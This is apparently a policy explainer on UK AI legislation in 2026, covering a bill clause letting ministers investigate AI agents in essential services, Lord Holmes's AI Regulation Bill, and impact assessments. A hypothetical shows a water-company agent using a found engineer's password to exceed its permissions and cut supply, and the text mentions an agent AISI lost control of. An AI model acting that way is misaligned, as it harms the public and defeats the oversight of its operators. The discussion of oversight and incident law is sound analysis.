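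John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on other people's work without permission may be infringing copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. The law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A shortage of data centres doesn't protect Britain from foreign models either, because people in Britain can use them as soon as they are released.

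On 12 October, a few days after Breese's article appeared, Narayan sounded more willing to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech at Imperial College London, adding that the government would not rely on law alone. To argue that laws need expert institutions to enforce them, he compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. But the 1833 Act also gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, whereas AISI still needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

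Narayan did not say what would make a law necessary. The Conservatives' 2024 tests had at least indicated what evidence would count, and some of that evidence existed by then. AISI had reportedly missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. If so, that was a reason to doubt the voluntary system, even though access later improved. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among the gaps in the government's approach.

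On 30 November, Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people might not be able to control the result. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

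Two of the four "guardrails" Burnham wants in the compact are close to what Labour once planned to put in an Act. Developers would be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose AI amendment concerns agents in essential services. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

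## The 2026 clause on AI agents in essential services

The AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Burnham's government has come to a statutory power over advanced AI. It would let ministers investigate after the computer systems behind an essential service have been compromised, if the cause may be an AI agent that people had stopped overseeing or controlling. The amendment is far narrower than the law Labour promised in 2024, and would not require any developer to submit a model for testing before release.

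Ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October 2026 and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October, but it is not yet law. MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and peers were due to examine the MPs' own amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill can go back and forth until both Houses agree on the text.

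The remaining disagreement probably has little to do with AI. In October, peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

### Who is a regulated person

The clause would add to the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which date from 2018. These apply to large operators of essential services, such as energy and drinking water, and to three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Companies must take proportionate steps to secure the computer systems their services depend on and report serious incidents. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own field, according to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*,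 by the trade association ADS. For instance, the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees water companies in England, and the Information Commission oversees digital services.

The bill would bring in more kinds of company. "Regulated person" is the general term for anyone the rules cover.

| Kind of regulated person | Example | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an essential service | Water company, hospital trust | Covered since 2018 |
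| Digital service provider | Cloud computing company | Covered since 2018 |
| Data centre operator above a size threshold | Company that houses banks' servers | Bill would add |
| Large load controller | Company that manages the charging of many electric cars | Bill would add |
| Medium or large managed service provider | Company that runs a hospital's IT remotely | Bill would add |
| Critical supplier | Company whose failure could disrupt an essential service | Bill would let regulators designate |

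The minister told peers in July that managed service providers are on the list because they have "deep access into their customers' systems", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. An intruder who gets into one of these companies may be able to reach all its customers, and so may an AI agent that the company runs for them.

The bill does not cover most of the public sector, so it would not apply to an agent that wrongly stopped people's benefits. The Lords' National Resilience Committee called the bill's requirements a useful baseline but said "its scope is limited", and urged ministers to widen it.

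### What would trigger an investigation

Ministers could act only if the security of the relevant systems has been compromised and a loss of oversight or control over an AI agent may be the reason. They would not need to prove that this was the reason before acting. This makes sense, because in the first hours after an incident nobody may know whether an engineer, a criminal or an agent changed a setting. But it also gives ministers wide discretion, because in a company that uses agents throughout its business, an agent could be the cause of almost any failure.

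The government had been worried about this kind of event for some time. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and a House of Lords Library briefing quoted the warning.

Much dangerous AI behaviour would still not meet the conditions. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a power station and it obeys, the criminal has not lost control of it, though the bill's ordinary rules would apply to the attack. If the criminal instead hijacked an agent belonging to the power station, the operator would have lost control of its own software.

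The clause would also probably not have applied to the worst episode in AISI's accidental incident of July 2026. AISI had lost control of the agent, but the agent targeted a public software project, which was not an essential service. The clause also does not cover an agent that misbehaves inside a developer's own laboratory without touching a regulated person's systems.

Parliament would leave the definitions to regulations, which could change the clause's scope considerably. Water companies have long used software that adjusts pumps without human approval. If "AI agent" covers all such software, ministers could investigate fairly routine faults. If it covers only systems built on large language models, they might have no power over a badly trained pump controller that cuts off a town's water. "Loss of oversight" is also hard to define, because someone may watch an agent's every action on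 a screen and still not understand what it is doing.

### Powers to inspect and test

Ministers would be able to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, and require developers to test their own models. Companies that did not comply could be penalised. Smith (2026) describes the inspection and testing powers as "very broad discretion" in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the comment website UnHerd.

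Regulators can already inspect the companies they supervise under the 2018 rules. The clause would give ministers their own AI-specific powers. These could be useful if the same agent failed at a water company, a hospital and a port, because three regulators might otherwise investigate the failures as separate accidents. But the clause would also put a minister in charge of an investigation that might embarrass the government, for example if ministers had encouraged hospitals to adopt the agent.

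The powers are mainly for investigating incidents rather than stopping them. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in early September peers had asked for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. The amendment did not go that far, but another part of the bill would let ministers give regulated persons national security directions, which they might be able to use to make a company disconnect an agent.

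### Duties that would come later

The government also plans duties on incidents, evidence and notification, which depend on regulations that ministers have yet to make. Telecompaper reported that ministers would also consult industry. Narayan set out the broad aims in the 12 October statement to Parliament, saying the government was looking at how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk "across organisations", and understand AI incidents well enough to share the lessons.

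A near miss might be an agent trying and failing to open a system it had no permission to use. An operator can learn little from one such event. Ten at different companies using the same model would be a warning, but only if the companies reported them to someone who could compare them. The threshold for reporting is hard to set because agents make many small mistakes, and a regulator that received a report of each one would struggle to find those that mattered.

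Evidence about an agent can disappear quickly. To reconstruct what it did, an investigator would want its instructions, a log of its actions and the exact version of the model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it may replace that version within weeks, and the operator will have no copy. A duty to keep evidence would therefore have limited use if it applied only to the operator.

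Notification raises a similar problem because neither the operator nor the developer has all the relevant information. The operator knows that something strange has happened on its network, while the developer may know that other customers have reported the same thing. The bill clearly covers the operator but may not cover the developer.

### An imaginary incident at a water company

Suppose a water company with two million customers uses an AI agent to plan its maintenance. A British software firm runs the agent for the company, using a model that an American developer hosts on its own computers. An engineer is supposed to approve any change to the pumps.

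At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent is trying to finish a job but does not have permission to read one pump's settings. It finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance note and logs in. Nobody notices, and the water keeps flowing. The company's duty to secure its systems already applies, and its regulator could later ask why the password was in a file that the agent could read. If an alarm had stopped the agent at this point, the company might not have had to report the near miss.

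An hour later, the agent lowers the pressure in part of the network, and thousands of homes lose their supply. Staff cut the agent off at five. Under the 2018 rules, the company has up to 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects its service. According to Business Quarter, the bill would require a short notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, both of which the National Cyber Security Centre would receive. The bill also covers significant security incidents that have not interrupted a service, so the company might have had to report the stolen password even if the agent had gone no further.

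The software firm would have duties too if it is large enough to count as a managed service provider. It would have to report to the Information Commission, then identify the customers the incident was likely to have harmed and tell them what had happened. But its duty to customers begins only after it submits its full report, which may be three days after it discovered the problem. In the meantime, a second water company using the same agent could have the same accident, unless the firm chose to warn it sooner.

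By Monday, engineers suspect the agent but cannot rule out an intruder. Ministers could still investigate, provided that the regulations' definition of "AI agent" covered this one. Inspectors could examine the water company's records, and testers could give the agent the same job on a simulated network to see whether it takes the password again. If the company refused to cooperate, ministers could penalise it. The investigators would probably also want the American developer to test the underlying model. The most disputed part of the clause is whether they could insist on this.

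| Step | What it rests on | Does it still need regulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Company secures its systems | 2018 rules | No, already in force |
| Company reports the loss of supply within 72 hours | 2018 rules | No, already in force |
| Company sends a first notification within 24 hours | Bill | No new duty needed, but the bill must pass and take effect |
| Software firm warns its customers | Bill | No new duty needed, but the bill must pass and take effect |
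| Company reports a near miss involving an agent | Government plan | Yes |
| Company keeps evidence of what the agent did | Government plan | Yes |
| Minister decides that the clause applies | AI clause | Yes, for the definitions |
| Minister orders inspections and tests, and penalises refusal | AI clause | Yes, because the powers depend on those definitions |

Royal Assent would not bring all of this into effect at once. ADS notes that the bill's measures will start in phases.

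### Who would respond on the night

On 12 October, a week before it tabled the clause, the government announced that it was also planning how to respond during an incident, when an investigation is of little help to people without water. Narayan told Parliament that the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support those affected. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and DCMS are working on the plans, and ministers want to create a specialist team for major incidents.

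The Cabinet Office argued that ordinary emergency planning might not be enough, because an incident involving agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. Copies of one agent could fail in many places within minutes, whereas a flood affects one region and gives some warning. Officials might also have to ask a company in California to switch the agent off.

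These plans are policy, not law, and were at an early stage in October. They do not need an Act, since officials can rehearse an emergency and agree who should contact whom without one. The government has some practical experience from two pilot schemes that used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments. But containing an agent run by another organisation is a different task, and a response team may need a company's cooperation before any investigator has the power to demand it.

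### Could the clause reach foreign developers?

Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds something on an open-weight one, a regulator might treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. In Smith's view, ministers could then investigate the developer, wherever it is based. Defenders of the clause reply that building a model does not by itself bring a firm into scope.

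The bill has no category for AI developers. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, two peers who often work on technology law, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. They explained in a note to the amendment that they wanted to probe whether the definition already included AI agents and large language models. Members use such amendments to make a minister explain a bill's wording on the record, so this one suggests that the answer was not obvious.

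But a developer can come into scope through other services it provides. Google and Microsoft both build models and sell cloud computing, so they are already regulated as cloud providers. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet might also count as one, depending on how a regulator reads the definition. A firm that runs agents inside its customers' networks resembles a managed service provider. One proposed amendment would have excluded firms that only develop or license software, unless their support work gave them continuing administrative control of a customer's systems. An agent that can install software and change settings has that kind of control.

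The bill would cover the newly regulated companies if they provided the relevant services in Britain, wherever they were established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Penalties would be harder to enforce against a company with no British assets.

The critical supplier route is narrower than Smith suggests, at least in the bill as ministers introduced it in 2025. A regulator must designate each critical supplier, so a developer would not become one merely because a power company bought its product. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated person and rely on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential services, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

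In the imaginary incident, the American developer sells to the software firm, not the water company. If the software firm is a regulated person, the developer still directly supplies a regulated person, and a regulator could consider designating the developer. If the firm is too small to be regulated, the developer lacks that link. The case for designation is weaker in Smith's open-weight example. When a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may not know, and a failure of the developer's computers would not affect the company.

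The critics are right that the bill could reach some foreign developers, most plausibly those that host models on which essential services heavily depend. Their case is weaker if they mean that it would automatically cover every company whose model is used in a British power station. The defenders' claim is accurate but not very reassuring to large developers, since few of them only build models.

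Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence against hackers, and that more regulation might make companies slower to release them there. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The gap between Britain and the EU is consistent with regulation causing delay. However, the British delays happened without a frontier AI law or this clause, so the figures provide little evidence of how much a power to investigate accidents would add to them.

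### A week from tabling to agreement

Ministers did not table the clause until October 2026. MPs had finished with the bill by 16 June. According to Parliament's page on the bill, two Lords committees had also reported on it in July, including the one that checks whether bills give ministers too much power. Neither MPs nor those committees could have considered the clause in that earlier work.

The government had proposed other late additions in August, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026).

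Smith complained that the debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause in either House. MPs had another, more limited chance in November, when they had to consider the Lords' amendments. Debates at that stage are usually short and have to cover every change the Lords have made. MPs also don't hear from witnesses at that stage, whereas a Commons committee had taken evidence on the rest of the bill in February.

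On 12 October the government said it was considering changes to the bill to address loss of control, and promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the changes. It tabled the clause seven days later, which left little time for that. Its stronger defence of the timing is that the details are still open, since industry will be consulted before ministers write the regulations. Agents are also changing quickly, and AISI's own accident happened after the bill had left the Commons.

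Consultation is a reasonable way to decide what a water company should record in its logs, but it is a poor substitute for parliamentary debate on whom ministers may investigate, because it would take place after Parliament had already granted the power.

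## Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, clause by clause

Lord Holmes's private member's bill leaves much more to ministers than the agent clause does. It would create an AI Authority and require every business that uses AI to appoint an AI officer and developers to account for their training data. But ministers would write most of the detailed rules and could later rewrite much of the bill. The 2023 text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses on five pages.

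### Two introductions, no Commons debate

Holmes introduced the bill in the Lords on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley summit. Peers gave it a second reading, its first full debate, on 22 March 2024. Several criticised the text that month. Nobody tabled an amendment, however, so on 24 April the House dropped the committee stage, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. The Lords passed the bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, before MPs had debated it.

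Holmes hoped to reintroduce his bill on 17 July 2024, the day of Labour's first King's Speech, according to Computer Weekly. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no activity after that day. The second bill fell without a debate when the session ended in the spring of 2026. Holmes does not appear to have introduced a third version by December 2026.

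The two bills seem to be the same in substance. Whittaker wrote in *AI Regulations for the UK*, a 2025 briefing for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the bill "remains the same" as in November 2023. When Holmes published a paper in February 2026 on the case for legislation, he still directed readers to the 2023 text.

### Who would have to do what

Several clauses bind only ministers or the Authority. If they ignored a duty, the main remedy would be judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The clauses on businesses depend almost entirely on regulations, which "may create offences" and impose fines, but the bill itself does not specify any offences or fines.

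| Clause | Who must do what | Left to regulations | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Authority | Ministers must create it | Its set-up and any change to its functions | Judicial review |
| 2. Principles | The Authority must have regard to them | Any change to the principles | Judicial review |
| 3. Sandboxes | The Authority must build them with regulators | Any change to the definition | Judicial review |
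| 4. AI officer | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI must designate one | The duty itself | Penalties, if regulations create them |
| 4. Company reporting | Quoted companies must describe their use of AI and name the officer | Any change to the wording | Existing company law |
| 5. Training data | Anyone involved in training AI must give the Authority records and assurances | The duty itself, including the form of consent | Penalties, if regulations create them |
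| 5. Labelling | Suppliers must warn customers and let them refuse consent | The duty itself | Penalties, if regulations create them |
| 5. Audit | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI must admit accredited auditors | The duty itself | Penalties, if regulations create them |
| 6. Public engagement | The Authority must run a long-term programme | Nothing | Judicial review |

Clause 7 defines AI, clause 8 governs the regulations, and clause 9 applies the bill to the whole United Kingdom from the day it becomes law.

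### The AI Authority

Clause 1 gives the Authority eleven functions. The Authority would make sure that "relevant regulators" took account of AI and did so consistently. It would look for gaps in their responsibilities and review whether older laws, such as those on product safety, were adequate for AI. It would also monitor risks across the economy, accredit auditors, educate businesses and the public, and work towards rules compatible with those of other countries.

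Most of this resembles the central functions that the 2023 White Paper gave to officials. Holmes told the Lords that the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit at DSIT, according to Hansard's *Second Reading*. The main difference is that an Act would require the work, so the government could not quietly drop it if priorities changed or the department was broken up. The bill does not specify how many staff the Authority would have, who would run it or who would pay for it, although regulations could require fees.

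The Authority's powers are limited for the job it is given. It must "ensure alignment" between regulators, but the bill gives it no power to direct them. If the FCA and the Information Commission interpreted the fairness principle in conflicting ways, the Authority could point out the conflict and try to persuade them to resolve it. The bill also doesn't let it investigate companies, hear complaints or impose fines.

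In December 2023 the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines bills for excessive ministerial power, drew attention in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* to how much ministers could alter. They could rewrite the Authority's functions, the principles and the definition of a sandbox, and they could dissolve the Authority. A minister would have to consult first, but would choose whom to consult. The bill's wording also leaves it unclear whether Parliament would have to approve a dissolution.

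The committee observed that the bill never defines "relevant regulators". Holmes admitted to the Lords that the phrase was doing "some quite heavy lifting" and said he meant any regulator in a sector where people develop or use AI.

### Principles and sandboxes

Clause 2 contains the White Paper's five principles and nine more. Businesses should be open about their use of AI, test it "thoroughly and transparently" and obey existing law. AI should be inclusive by design and meet the needs of older, disabled and poorer people. It should not discriminate unlawfully or, as far as reasonably practicable, perpetuate unlawful discrimination found in its data. Any burden on businesses should be proportionate to the benefits.

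Holmes describes clause 2 as putting the principles on a statutory footing, which is true in a limited sense, because the clause obliges only the Authority to have regard to them. The due-regard duty that the Conservative government proposed in 2023 would have applied to the regulators, so its plan was stronger than Holmes's bill on this point. Clause 2 places no duty on businesses, so a business that failed to test its AI thoroughly would not break it.

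The sandboxes in clause 3 would let firms test new products on real customers on a small scale, with help choosing consumer safeguards. A firm whose product needed a regulator's authorisation would have to get it before testing. Clause 3 contains no power to suspend existing law, unlike the Regulating for Growth Bill.

### The AI officer and company reports

Ministers would have to make regulations requiring "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to have a designated AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, so far as reasonably practicable, that the data it used in AI was unbiased. The first duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, so an officer who had taken every sensible precaution could still breach it if the system proved biased.

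The other half of clause 4 would amend the Companies Act 2006 so that a company's strategic report has to cover its use of AI and the officer's activities. The strategic report is the part of the annual report in which directors explain how the business is doing. The provision being amended applies only to quoted companies, broadly those with shares on a major stock exchange, so the duty would cover a listed bank but not a private recruitment software company. It also applies only to information that readers need to understand the business. Unlike the bill's other duties on businesses, this one would not have to wait for regulations.

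Clause 4 applies only to businesses and quoted companies, so both its parts leave out most public bodies, including government departments. In *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) cites an investigation that found an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. For such claimants, Holmes relies on the principles in clause 2 and points to Lord Clement-Jones's separate bill on automated decisions in the public sector.

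### Training data, labels and audits

Under clause 5, anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they had used. They would also have to assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright law. This could be the bill's most demanding duty for a frontier developer, which may have trained its model on a large part of the public internet.

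Holmes has said that artists and writers should be paid, but the clause does not mention payment. Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer with a background in the visual arts, said in the March 2024 debate that artists would have welcomed a specific clause on payment. The bill also lets regulations treat consent as implied unless the owner opts out. A minister could therefore use it to introduce something close to the opt-out scheme that angered artists a year later, although developers would still have to disclose what they had used.

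Under the labelling duty, anyone who supplies a product or service involving AI must give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels, and a chance to give or refuse consent in advance. Read literally, this covers both a medical chatbot and a spelling checker. The duty also leaves open what a supplier must do for a customer who refuses. A bank might have to offer a loan decision made without AI, or it might be allowed to turn the customer away.

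The bill would require businesses to let independent auditors, accredited by the Authority, examine their "processes and systems". This would give outsiders a way to check companies' claims about their systems. The bill does not specify how often audits should happen, who would choose and pay the auditor, or whether anyone would publish the results.

### Public engagement and the definition of AI

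Holmes has said that clause 6, on public engagement, is probably the most important in the bill. It would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to ask the public how best to do it. It would not require anyone to act on what the public says. Holmes gave Taiwan's "Alignment Assemblies", a form of public consultation, as a model.

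Clause 7 defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to pursue an objective by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting the data using processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI. Holmes told peers that he had deliberately made it broad.

Clause 7's definition of AI may be broader than the White Paper's description, which relied on adaptivity and autonomy. Because the clause covers programming as well as training, it could include software that follows fixed rules. A council program that ranks housing applicants by points might qualify if a court thought that awarding points approximated human judgement. Regulations under the bill could make it an offence to break a duty that depends on the definition. Ministers could rewrite much else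 in the bill, but they would have no power under it to amend clause 7.

### How Parliament would control the regulations

Both Houses would have to approve regulations that set up or changed the Authority, altered the principles, or created offences, fees or fines. Other regulations would take effect unless either House objected. A minister could therefore require every business in the country to have an AI officer without a vote in Parliament, as long as the regulations contained no penalties. Regulations that applied to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland would also have to go before the relevant devolved legislature, but the Bill does not require its consent.

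### Does the bill require impact assessments?

Lord Holmes's bill does not require AI impact assessments. *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, an article on the 2025 version by the law firm Kennedys, lists "mandatory AI impact assessments" among the bill's contents, and other commentary makes the same claim. But no clause of the 2023 text requires a business to study whom its AI may affect, record the likely harm and say what it will do about it. The 2025 bill repeated that text, so it does not contain the duty either.

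The bill has no risk categories, though Kennedys also suggests that elements of it resemble the EU's classification of AI by risk. The closest provision is the principle that burdens should be proportionate to risk, which would not exempt anyone from a duty.

Four provisions come close to an impact assessment. The Authority would have regard to the principle that businesses should test their AI thoroughly, but this creates no duty to test. Accredited auditors could examine a system, though probably after the business had begun using it. An AI officer might well carry out an assessment to show that the business used AI safely, but the bill does not require one. The Authority would also assess risks itself, but across the whole economy rather than for each system. Ministers might try to require assessments in the regulations on officers or audits, but they would be adding a requirement that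 Parliament had not put in the bill.

### A 20-person firm buys a hiring tool

Suppose a 20-person architecture practice subscribes to software that ranks job applicants. The practice advertises one post, receives 400 applications and interviews the ten highest-ranked applicants. The company that sells the software built it on another developer's language model.

Nothing would change for the practice on the day the bill became law. It is not a quoted company, so it would have nothing new to report, and its other duties under the bill would not take effect until regulations were made. The Equality Act and data protection law would continue to apply.

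Once ministers had made the regulations, the practice would need an AI officer. Holmes says an existing employee can take on the role, so the office manager might get it. She would have to ensure that the tool was unbiased, but she could not inspect the model or its training data. Holmes notes in his 2025 report that Amazon dropped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities, after being trained on years of mostly male hiring. The office manager would be unlikely to spot such a pattern in ten interviews. In practice she would ask the software company for its test results and keep a copy of the reply.

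The duty to record training data would fall on the software company and the developer of the language model. It might also apply to the practice if the practice supplied its own past hiring records to customise the tool, since it would then arguably be "involved in training AI". Those records would include other people's data, so the practice would have to assure the Authority that it had their informed consent.

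The labelling duty in clause 5 would not obviously help the applicants. The software company would have to warn its customer, the practice. Job applicants are not customers of either business, so a literal reading of the clause would not entitle them to a label. Holmes's report cites the provisions on the Authority, the principles and the AI officer as helping a job seeker, but not clause 5.

The practice would also have to admit an accredited auditor. Auditing the software company would be far more useful, because one audit could cover hundreds of employers that use the same tool. But the text applies to every business that uses AI, so the regulations would have to include some way to spare the practice its own audit.

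A job applicant who suspected discrimination would still have to go to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act, or use the safeguards in data protection law if software had made the decision alone. The bill gives her no new right to an explanation or an appeal. Holmes often cites recruitment as an example of a field with no proper regulator, and the Authority's gap analysis would probably confirm this. Parliament would then have to pass another law to fill the gap.

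| Duty | Architecture practice | Software company | Developer of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate an AI officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on AI in the strategic report | No | Only if quoted | Only if quoted |
| Supply a record of training data | Only if it helps to train the tool | Yes, if it trained the tool further | Yes |
| Warn and label | Only for AI in services it sells | Yes, to the practice | Yes, to the software company |
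| Admit an auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The objections and Holmes's replies

Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister who answered the 2024 debate, said it was too soon to require AI officers even for developers of the most capable systems. He thought that for most uses the burden could become disproportionate to the risk. Holmes had tried to meet this objection when he opened the debate, saying that the role would not take up "a whole person" in a start-up and that the principle of proportionality would apply.

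The bill protects small firms less than its proportionality principle suggests, because the principle binds the Authority, while ministers would write the regulations. Ministers would have to consult the Authority, but clause 4 requires them to cover businesses of any size that use AI. They could lighten the duties of the designated AI officer, but even a café that used a chatbot to write its menu would need one. An amendment exempting small businesses from low-risk duties would answer much of this objection, but nobody proposed one in 2024.

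Lord Ranger, a Conservative, thought the Authority would need vast resources to oversee other regulators, monitor the economy and support innovation. He also argued that compulsory health warnings would not help build public trust in AI. Baroness Stowell, who then chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, could not support an AI authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest companies.

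Camrose said that no labelling technology had been shown to work at scale, while Holmes insists in *Our data, our decisions, our AI future* that the technology already exists. They may have been talking about different kinds of label. It is hard to mark an AI-generated image so that the mark survives copying and editing, but any company can put a notice on its website that a service uses AI. Clause 5 seems mainly to require such a notice.

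The government objected that creating the Authority would be premature while officials were already building a central function inside DSIT, though Camrose accepted that there might later be a case for moving that function out of government. Holmes answers the charge of duplication by saying that the Authority would be a "small 'r' regulator", which would check existing regulators' competence and find the gaps between them. The bill's text supports him, because the Authority could not take over the FCA's cases or punish its firms. Those limits also mean that it would have little to offer someone who fell into one of the gaps. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative who called the bill a "heroic first shot", thought the gap analysis should survive even if the rest did not.

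The bill also contains little specifically about frontier models. It sets no threshold for the most capable ones, requires no testing before release and does not mention loss of control or AISI. Frontier developers would have the same kinds of duties as the architecture practice, plus the training data records. Holmes chose this breadth because he wanted Parliament to deal with the AI that was already affecting people's jobs, loans and medical treatment, though he thought the Bletchley summit's focus on safety was understandable. If enacted as worded, his bill would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

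### Two governments decline

The Conservative government told the Lords at third reading that it did "not support the Bill". Camrose preferred to wait for legislation aimed at specific risks, and did not rule out a new law later (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024). Lord Leong, for Labour, welcomed the bill's principles, wished it well in the Commons, and promised that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation".

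Labour supported the principles but not the bill's design. Its election pledge covered a few developers, while most of the duties in Holmes's bill would fall on the far larger number of businesses that use AI. Lord Vallance, then a minister in the new government, told Holmes that existing regulators would deal with uses of AI and that ministers intended to legislate for "the frontier space", according to Parallel Parliament.

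### The June 2026 debate

Holmes returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 with an hour-long debate on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill. He said young people were failing to reach job shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them. The transcript on Westminster Brief shows that most speakers wanted some new law but disagreed about what kind.

Lord Thomas, the former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles and preferably a single regulator. Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, opposed a single regulator but supported a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles, a proposal close to the due-regard duty of 2023. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked her own government to consider regulating AI during development and requiring tests of high-risk systems before deployment.

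Baroness Harding, a Conservative, called for a commission like the Warnock committee, which studied human embryology in the 1980s, because she thought society needed a proper debate before Parliament wrote the rules. The Warnock inquiry began in 1982 and the resulting Act took effect in 1991. Holmes had already said in 2025 that he did not think Parliament had nine years to legislate on AI.

Another Conservative argued against any cross-sector regulator. He said companies already had commercial reasons to make AI safe, citing Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos, and that red tape would favour firms rich enough to run compliance departments. He wanted Britain to agree transnational rules with the United States instead. The Mythos example looked weaker after the September dispute over Mythos 5.1.

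The minister defended regulating most AI at the point of use, and cited the letters to 19 regulators and the planned sandboxes. A Conservative peer asked why Labour had dropped its commitment to cross-sector legislation, although Labour had committed only to legislation for frontier developers. The minister did not correct the peer or explain what had happened to the frontier bill. She repeated that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors.

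Holmes then asked what happened in a field with no competent regulator. The minister answered a different part of his question, saying that consistency was not always "the most appropriate or first-order principle" and that each regulator could best judge how to apply its own duties. She did not say which regulator was responsible for recruitment, the example Holmes had used since 2024.

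## Mandatory impact assessments: what exists and what has been proposed

Lord Holmes's bill would not require impact assessments, but data protection law already requires them for many AI systems. An organisation writes an impact assessment about its own plans, ideally while it can still easily change or drop them. The assessment's value depends mostly on who reads it and what must happen if the findings are bad.

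"AI impact assessment" can refer to three quite different exercises.

| Subject | Who does it, and when | Who normally sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals' data | The organisation using the data, before it starts | Its own managers; the Information Commission if a high risk remains | The Commission can restrict or ban the use |
| Effects on rights and equality | A public body, before and during a policy | Its own decision-makers; a court if someone sues | The court can rule the policy unlawful |
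| Dangerous capabilities of a model | The developer or AISI, usually before release | The developer and some officials | The developer decides what to do |

No British law requires tests for dangerous capabilities, and these tests have little in common with other kinds of impact assessment. Testing whether a model can break into a network does not show whether a benefits tool is unfair to disabled people. A law requiring "AI impact assessments" would therefore have to specify which kind.

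### Data protection impact assessments

The main duty is in Article 35 of the UK GDPR, which still has its old EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three uses always count:

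- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of criminal records or sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

The Information Commission must publish a longer list. That list, *Examples of processing ‘likely to result in high risk’*, still appears under the initials of the Commission's predecessor, the ICO. It includes AI only in combination with another risk factor, but it separately includes decisions about access to a service, opportunity or benefit that depend "to any extent" on automated decision-making. This second category probably covers most software for hiring, lending and benefits, even if a person makes the final decision.

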